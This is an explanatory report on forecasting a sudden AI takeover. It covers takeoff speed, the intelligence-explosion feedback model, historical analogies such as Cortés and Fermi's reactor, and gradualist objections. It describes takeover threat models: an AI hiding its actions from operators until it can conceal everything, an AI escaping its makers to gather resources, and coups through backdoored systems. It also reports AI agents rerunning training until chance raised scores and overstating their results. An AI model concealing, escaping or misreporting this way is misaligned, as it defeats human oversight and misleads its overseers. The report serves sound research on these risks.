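# Sudden AI takeover and the use of historical analogies to forecast it

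## What a sudden takeover would be, and what history is asked to show

A sudden AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence system, or a group of people controlling one, gains effective control of the world within days to a few years, before others can respond. Nothing like it has happened, so forecasters look to events that resemble it in some respect, such as the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the atomic bomb, short wars, military coups and past jumps in technology. They disagree about how useful these comparisons are.

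Comparisons of this kind now appear in newspapers too. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, the columnist Ross Douthat (2026) compared today's public to Europeans in about 1500, who knew that Columbus had found something but relied for the details on adventurers with every reason to exaggerate. Douthat matched three things Columbus might have found with three views of AI. Some profitable islands correspond to the view that AI will matter about as much as the internet, whole continents to the expectation of a second Industrial Revolution, and the Fountain of Youth to the expectation that humans will merge with their machines or be killed by them. The second possibility turned out to be right about the Americas, but Douthat adds that nobody could have been sure of it in 1500 and that it may be wrong about AI. He also says that the New World took decades or centuries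 to show its full effects, while AI is moving much faster.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, asks whether an "AI Hiroshima", a disaster terrible enough to frighten governments, would make them cooperate. He doubts it. Although only a handful of states built nuclear weapons, a quarter of a century passed between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. He compares AI development to ten Manhattan Projects competing for profit, and he sees no threat of mutual destruction restraining the United States and China.

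In their columns, Douthat uses the past to describe a state of uncertainty, and Garton Ash uses it to guess how governments react to a shock. Neither predicts a takeover. Forecasters of takeover want to draw much more from past events, and their first difficulty is that they do not all define "takeover" the same way.

### Speed, smoothness and power

Arguments about takeover often run together how fast AI improves, how smoothly it improves, and how quickly power changes hands.

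Most writing on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is about its speed. The endpoint is *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI helps AI produce the next.

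The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead measures takeoff by economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares his definition with Bostrom's. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards. The two definitions can also give different results. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a week and told nobody, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition even though economic output outside the laboratory had hardly changed.

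Whether progress is smooth is a separate question from how fast it is. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong, counts progress as continuous when it follows a single trend, however steep, and as discontinuous when ability, or the rate at which ability grows, jumps. On a graph of world output over 10,000 years, the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion, but one accelerating curve fits the whole record, so by this definition it was fast and continuous. Forecasters measure the size of a *discontinuity* in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a performance measure has been rising by two points a year and then gains twenty at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Continuous progress gives more warning, because weaker versions of a dangerous system arrive before the dangerous one and cause trouble that people can notice,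 even if the interval is short.

How fast or smoothly AI improves does not determine who ends up in charge. In *Superintelligence 7*, a later instalment of the same reading group, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners might control different copies. Grace called this the usual outcome for new technologies. People may also take a long time to let AI do what it can do. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten. One can therefore consistently expect a very fast takeoff and no takeover, or slow, smooth progress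 that ends in a sudden takeover if a small lead turns out to be enough.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks the takeover story into six conditions. A superintelligent agent comes into existence. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly or slowly. It then converts knowledge into control, quickly or slowly. Control and knowledge together make it capable of catastrophe. Finally, it misuses that capability at once, eventually or never. Luuk defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, which is stricter than this report's definition of "sudden" as days to a few years.

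The fast route through this chain requires five things: the agent exists, it has or quickly gets the knowledge, it quickly gets control, the knowledge and control are enough for a takeover, and it acts soon. If a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The probability of a sudden takeover could be higher, because Luuk's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a slower route might still fit inside a few years. The calculation shows that five steps can each be likely while the full sequence is not, and it lets a critic dispute a specific step. Luuk disputes the acquisition of knowledge, arguing that physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter, but concedes that purely digital work offers much less protection.

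### Advantage, control and the point of no return

Bostrom calls the kind of lead that would make takeover possible a *decisive strategic advantage*. Grace summarizes it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder might choose not to use it, but using it may create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

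A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from present and future attack. The advantage also depends on how far behind the rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A very advanced system might decisively beat a competitor that still had today's AI, yet give no such advantage over a competitor one level behind. For the historical argument, the relevant figure is therefore the size of the lead over the *nearest* rival, which accounts of famous inventions often leave out.

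The party with the advantage could be an AI or a person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to subvert any existing political or military authority. An engineer might get that control by planting a backdoor in the system. In a snap coup, the AI follows orders, and the danger comes from the person giving them. In a takeover by an AI, the system acts on goals that its makers did not intend and can no longer correct.

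The boundary between a person seizing power with AI and an AI seizing power for itself may not hold in practice. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could keep the power it had taken. Although this is conjecture, the distinction still affects which precedents are relevant. Past coups are fairly direct precedents for a person who seizes a state with new tools, but they apply to an AI seizing power for itself only if the AI resembles a conspirator in the ways that made coups succeed.

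Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date worth forecasting is the *point of no return*, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. That point might come years before anyone sees an AI in command. He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is safely confined in one laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them to stop. In the second, weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that no government will take a warning seriously. Kokotajlo also allows that people could lose influence gradually over several years, with no single day marking the point of no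 return.

### Catastrophes that strike and catastrophes that add up

That last possibility is the starting point for a different view of AI risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* catastrophes with *accumulative* ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

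Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch everyone, privacy is gone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, states cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Each of these harms looks survivable alone, but they amplify one another. They come from many separate systems acting in particular sectors, whereas in the decisive type a single superintelligence causes damage everywhere at once.

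Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This answers only part of the objection, because the pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast but gives no evidence that societies cannot recover from them.

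Sudden takeover mostly fits the decisive type, but only loosely. A small group that used AI to take control of the world and kept everyone alive would have carried out a sudden takeover, but whether it had also caused a catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's sense would depend on what it did next. In the 2040 scenario, by contrast, nobody ends up in control. Both types can also end quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control. Trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, and prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, but trading had been shifting to machines for years.

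### From one case to a rate

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could study the plans or ask how the builder's last twenty kitchens went. Those twenty are a *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster groups with a new one. If twelve ran late, the *base rate* of lateness, its frequency within the class, is 60 percent. But suppose the house is a century old and the job involves moving the pipes. If four of the builder's five kitchens of that sort ran late, the base rate for that class is 80 percent. The second class resembles the new job more closely but contains fewer cases, and there is no rule for exactly where to stop narrowing.

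Forecasters of AI must also choose which past cases to compare it with, and the cases available to them are worse. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* starts with all technologies, observes that most improved without sudden jumps, and concludes that we should presume AI will do the same unless there are specific reasons to think otherwise. Someone who instead compares AI to new military powers that met unprepared opponents will probably reach a different estimate.

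### Four jobs for a historical case

Much of the disagreement over historical analogies arises because people use the same case for different purposes. One such case is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his local allies captured the Aztec capital.

A writer can use a historical conquest as an *existence proof*, a single case showing that something can happen. Kokotajlo does so in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, concluding that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, though he says the cases prove nothing about AI. One well-documented example is enough, however many other expeditions failed. A critic can still dispute how the example is described. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000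 and 200,000 allied warriors, so his conquest shows what a small force can do at the head of a very large coalition.

The same sentence can also be used to estimate how often such conquests succeed, and then the failures matter a great deal. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one reader argued that since Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Incas, the outcome was "not a fluke". Two successes are evidence against pure luck, but they do not give a rate, because two conquests in two attempts would support a very different forecast from two in forty. Kokotajlo replies to the charge of cherry-picking that the conquistadors did not have many failures, and reports having guessed that a third such conqueror must exist before finding one, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. That is a fair small test of the pattern, but someone looking for successful conquerors could find them even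 if most attempts failed. A usable frequency requires a list of expeditions chosen without regard to their outcomes.

The writer may instead want to know why Cortés won. Kokotajlo credits somewhat better technology together with strategic and diplomatic skill. Matthew Barnett, responding to the post, credits smallpox and other Old World diseases. A very capable AI might have the same advantage if skill decided the outcome, but the case is much weaker evidence about AI if disease did. Settling this requires comparing campaigns that had one factor and lacked the other; counting conquests isn't enough. Garton Ash's use of Hiroshima also depends on a causal assumption, that fear of mutual destruction restrained the nuclear powers.

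Finally, Cortés can illustrate a point, for instance that a takeover might look like one human faction, with an AI adviser, defeating another, rather than like robots fighting humans. Chin uses Chile's 1973 coup in this way, to show an established government quickly losing control to an organised opponent that gave little warning, and notes the difference that humans carried out all of it. An illustration only has to resemble its subject in the respect it illustrates, so it would be no objection to Chin that most coups fail, or to Kokotajlo that most expeditions failed. For the same reason, neither example is grounds for raising an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

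## The case for a sudden jump in AI capability

People who expect a sudden takeover rely mainly on an argument about how AI research works, and use history to make it believable. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, reasoning that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the argument depends on this step repeating, with each machine designing a successor that is a better designer than itself.

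### From automated research to an overwhelming lead

AI researchers work largely at a computer, where they come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and read the results. If AI systems could do all of this, the company that owned them could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, around the clock, and its progress would no longer depend on how many talented people it could hire.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models how an intelligence explosion would start. In this model, the speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals the skilled effort going into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people supply it. Once the system supplies most of it, every gain in intelligence increases the effort, and progress speeds up unless the remaining improvements get harder just as fast.

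Several companies may well reach this point at about the same time, so one could dominate only if it then pulled ahead of the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects statements from people who think the feedback loop would create that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, suggests that a company only months ahead could have AI well above human level while its rivals' AI was still roughly at human level. OpenAI's rival Anthropic once told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

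The leader then uses its AI to work on everything else, including weapons. Proponents mention cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. The argument depends on the technical lead turning into lasting control, but whether a lead of any size would do so is a separate dispute.

The best-known versions of this story differ on how quickly AI improves and how far the leading project gets ahead. Bostrom considers an explosive takeoff likely. He argues that rivals would have no time to catch up if the takeoff lasted days, but that several projects would probably be close together if it lasted years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, describes a visible build-up. A fictional company uses its AI to make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, then several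 times faster, and eventually makes a year's worth of progress every week. Shortages of computing power hold it back throughout, and a Chinese competitor stays only months behind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects much less warning. He thinks world output will grow at its usual pace until AI ends the world, because regulation and habit delay the adoption of weaker systems and a dangerous system has reasons to hide. An AI that can conceal only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators will wait to act until it can conceal everything, so a small gain in ability can completely change its behaviour.

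In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its makers and gathers money, helpers and computers. It is still wary of building a smarter successor, because it cannot be sure the successor would share its goals. The intelligence explosion comes late in the story, so refuting the feedback loop answers Bostrom and *AI 2027* more fully than it answers Yudkowsky and Soares.

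### The arithmetic of the feedback loop

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have built a simple model of the loop. In the model, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles, where "quality" means how much research a given set of chips can do. Total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for quality to double once more, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the researchers are AI systems running on that software, so they do twice as much work per month after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

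Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and an infinite series of doublings would take about 29 months in total. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

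| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Leader's advantage at that point over a rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | 1.15 times |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 6 times |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 months | 29 times |

The last column follows from the same arithmetic, assuming the rival travels the same path six months later and cannot copy the leader. Under plain exponential growth, the row where *r* equals 1, a rival six months behind stays six months behind and half as good. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential. This is a weak point in the usual account of how one project pulls ahead. *The three main doctrines* describes progress under automated research as "exponentially compounding" and concludes that any gap between competitors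 could only grow.

Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, a range that includes both explosion and slowdown, with 1.2 as their central guess. After allowing for some of the complications below, they gave about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

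The simple model leaves out shortages of computing power, experiments that take a fixed time to run, and physical limits on how good software can get. It also keeps *r* constant for every doubling, although the easy improvements presumably come first.

Some of those limits might be overcome. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill add two more loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI builds more chip factories. They estimate that all three loops together could multiply the effective computing power available to AI by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The hardware loops start more slowly because the chips and factories have to be built. They also spread power more widely, since making chips involves many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion could take place inside one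 company. The argument for a fast jump with a single winner therefore depends heavily on software alone.

### How short can the loop get?

Ord starts from a more general version of the same model, in which the growth rate of an AI's ability *A* is proportional to *A* raised to some power *p*. Davidson's *r* corresponds to a *p* of 2 − 1/*r*, and the threshold is 1 for both. Above it, ability in the model approaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. People in the field expect the equation to describe reality well for a while and then fail, and none of them expects an infinite result.

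Ord shows that this all-or-nothing pattern comes partly from the choice of equation. If growth is proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*, ability grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Such equations are relevant because AI improves in steps. A company designs a model, trains it, and uses it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Even a fixed gain per cycle is enough if the cycles shorten that quickly, but large gains cannot produce a singularity if the cycles stay long.

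Ord doubts that real generation times can shrink that far. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as machines replaced people, settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

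In the worked example with *r* = 1.5, the sixteenth doubling takes less than six days. Suppose instead that each trip round the loop produces one doubling and takes at least a month. From the ninth doubling onwards, quality then doubles once a month. It no longer approaches infinity in a finite time, but it still improves by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Ord warns against taking comfort from his result, since even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress every year.

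Another of Ord's reservations is that doubling software efficiency gives a company twice as many AI researchers, or the same number working twice as fast, without making any of them more intelligent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Ord treats the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he points out that there is still no model of intelligence itself.

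### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues against the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad holds that anyone predicting such extreme growth needs a great deal of evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect growth to fade. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they count Thorstad's paper among the strongest cases against one.

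One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the same figures can support the other side. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so density doubled roughly five times for every doubling of effort. In Davidson's terms, *r* was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. That figure is not a reliable estimate for AI, because chipmakers were also spending more and more on factories and chip density is a poor stand-in for research ability. Still, the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without *r* falling below 1.

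Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument, because chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. A program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the right one for intelligence in general, so neither Thorstad nor his opponents have shown whether returns diminish.

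Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. If experiments on scarce chips take up a tenth of research time and cannot be sped up, research can get at most ten times faster, even if everything else becomes instant. Believers in an explosion reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments. That is surely true to some extent, but nobody has shown how many fewer they would need.

The two sides partly agree about physical limits. Ord accepts that intelligence may level off well short of perfection because of the hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data, or flaws in the system that began the process. They disagree about whether the limit is just above human ability or far beyond it, and the feedback model does not determine which.

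Thorstad's main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it assumes recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, will stay low for long enough. Ord's mathematics supports this objection, because returns measured over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will explode. If the measured returns, *r*, were 1.5 this year, that would be evidence for an explosion, but *r* could still fall below 1 after three more doublings.

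### How much AI research can AI do?

The model also assumes that AI does all the research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, tested this directly in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which two leading AI systems had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

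OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15 percent after correcting for the fact that the model's technique slowed training and excluding gains from outside the rules. Even the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data still failed to match it, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

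This is a test of one invention, and the result is little guide to how soon models will pass it. But an independent experiment with a different design had a similar result. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers gave AI agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The papers' original authors reviewed the results, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had trouble recognising when a line of work was no longer worth pursuing, and each spent less than half of its budget.

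AI does far better on tasks where a computer can score the answer. Earlier in 2026, nine copies of Claude competed with two human researchers to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the humans closed 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days, and the copies of Claude closed 97 percent in another five days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its commercial models, it found no significant improvement.

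In November 2026, however, the evaluation group METR estimated from internal Anthropic data that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

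In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them. In the company's earlier data, agents were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. The two companies may define decisions differently.

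METR's doubling and Epoch AI's 15 percent are compatible, because AI can make a laboratory much faster while people choose the projects and catch the mistakes, and still do poorly when left alone. The argument for an explosion requires a speed-up that keeps growing because of the improvements it produces. A laboratory that stays twice as fast just reaches the same place in half the time. Whether the speed-up grows may depend on judgement, since AI that needs good human judgement at every step can speed up research only as far as the available judgement allows. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful.

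### The nuclear chain reaction

People who expect an intelligence explosion often compare it to nuclear fission. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to improvements in AI. He argues that an AI in which each improvement leads to an average of 1.0006 more has a completely different future from one at 0.9994, even though the two would look almost identical beforehand.

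A nuclear chain reaction illustrates a threshold well, and *r* has one too, but it is a worse guide to speed. Fermi's reactor took about two minutes to double its output because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after the atom splits, so a person had time to stop it with a control rod. In a bomb, *k* is around 2, a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, and the reaction ends within a millionth of a second. Ord's argument about AI likewise implies that crossing the threshold means growth will feed on itself, while the size of each step and the length of the loop determine whether anyone has time to react. The main loops in AI currently take months.

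The analogy with Fermi's pile fails in other ways too. Ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, but uranium atoms don't get harder to split. Fermi's team also counted neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance which layer would start the reaction. Nobody can do that for AI when estimates of *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody else could see the build-up, and that the pile produced almost no power an hour before it went critical. He is right that a nearly finished technology can have almost no effect on the world. But Fermi's team had all the warning they needed, so the analogy is much better support for a jump in AI that surprises outsiders than for one that surprises its builders.

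### Humans and the other apes

The other favourite precedent is the rise of humans. Humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees depends on what humans decide. In the analogy, evolution stands for AI training, the changes to the ape brain for a modest improvement in design or scale, and human dominance for superintelligence. Yudkowsky emphasises that the change was general, since brains that evolved through making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. He infers that, for some possible minds, a small change in design produces a very large gain in ability.

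The emergence of human intelligence is some evidence that capability can jump suddenly, but it was sudden only by the standards of evolution. Humans foraged for hundreds of thousands of years before they began farming.

Paul Christiano objects that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than useful intelligence, so usefulness could jump as a side effect. AI companies work directly on usefulness, and engineers who do that usually make gradual gains. Yudkowsky replies that this explains why evolution might have missed earlier opportunities but doesn't show that engineers won't encounter a large jump. The human case alone cannot settle the disagreement, so each side relies on its expectations about AI.

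The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison more thoroughly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns far faster during its life than its species adapts through natural selection, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Human ancestors then began passing on their knowledge, through imitation and later language, so each generation could build on what the last had learned. Pope attributes the jump in human ability to this accumulation of culture much more than to better brains. He argues that AI training can't produce a similar jump by ending such a loss, because models already retain what they learn in training and have already absorbed a large part of human culture from text.

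Pope's explanation fits the long delay between modern brains and modern technology, which an explanation based on brain design alone does not. His claim that AI has nothing similar left to gain is less well supported. Ord lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, among the skills that AI systems may still lack. If a model working on thousands of projects at once could keep what it learned on each and share it with every copy, the gain might resemble the one Pope describes in early humans. Pope also accepts that AI could take off quickly by contributing to AI research, so his objection removes only the evolutionary precedent, and the case for that feedback loop has to be judged on its own evidence.

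## The case for gradual change and divided power

Most people who expect gradual change agree that AI will help to improve AI, but they doubt that one project will cross a threshold and leave everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson made this case first, and Paul Christiano revived and extended it in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

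### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds one that can transform the world. He also argues that the less capable AI will have almost as large an effect. If both premises hold, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems arrive, and no project will leap from an ordinary economy to a decisive strategic advantage.

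Christiano argues that the profit motive would lead companies to build less powerful AI first. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he reasons that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone would have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because half a year of enormous profits would have repaid the cost. He reasons similarly about the feedback loop, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

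Gradual change can still mean very fast growth. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and to double over eight years before it doubles in two. The world economy usually grows around 3 percent a year, and at that rate it takes more than two decades to double. If the next doublings took eight, four, two and one years, output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years, and annual growth would rise from 9 percent to 100 percent. Christiano has described the future he expects as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a century of industrial change would take between one and ten years.

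Yudkowsky disputes the second premise, arguing that a precursor can contain 95 percent of the ideas in a later invention and have almost none of its effect. He argues that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that no company had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. But these are examples of single products, and Christiano's argument is about a whole industry. Yudkowsky concedes that industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest invention, but says everyone would still die even if someone sold a superhuman translator for six months first.

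Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how long before superintelligence a slightly worse AI will arrive. The gap could be five years or five days, and only the longer one would give governments and competitors time to react. The first half of Christiano's prediction looks good so far, since AI systems well short of superintelligence are already valuable and speeding up research. But Yudkowsky also expected useful precursors, so this evidence doesn't favor either view. A four-year doubling of world output would distinguish the two views, but nothing like it has started.

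Even if Christiano is right about growth, a takeover could be sudden by the definition used here, because the last few doublings in his forecast would happen within a few years. Gradualists who think a takeover is unlikely need another argument, about power.

### More power than everyone else combined

According to this argument, an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. It must either start with a great deal of power, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Such growth could happen if an intelligence explosion took place inside one project, but an explosion is more likely to be spread across many. Kokotajlo, who rejects this reasoning, calls it the "China Argument" and says he has heard versions of it from Christiano and Katja Grace. China, for example, has about a sixth of the world's people and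 a similar share of its output, but it is in no position to conquer everyone else.

If power can be added up, an actor with 20 percent of the world's power has to quadruple relative to the rest of the world to match it, which takes two doublings. An actor with 1 percent has to grow 99-fold, or between six and seven doublings, and one with 0.1 percent needs about ten. These are doublings of the ratio between the actor's power and everyone else's, so an AI project that grows tenfold while the rest of the world grows tenfold is no closer to matching it.

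In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) lists gradualists' reasons for thinking that no project will gain such an advantage, then replies to them. Gradualists argue that large technological jumps are rare, that innovations spread through trade and theft, so the second-best project is never far behind, and that weaker parties can ally against the leader. They add that the rest of the world will be going through its own intelligence explosion, so one project could pull ahead of all the others during the explosion only if it was already innovating faster than the rest of the world combined before the explosion began, which no company does.

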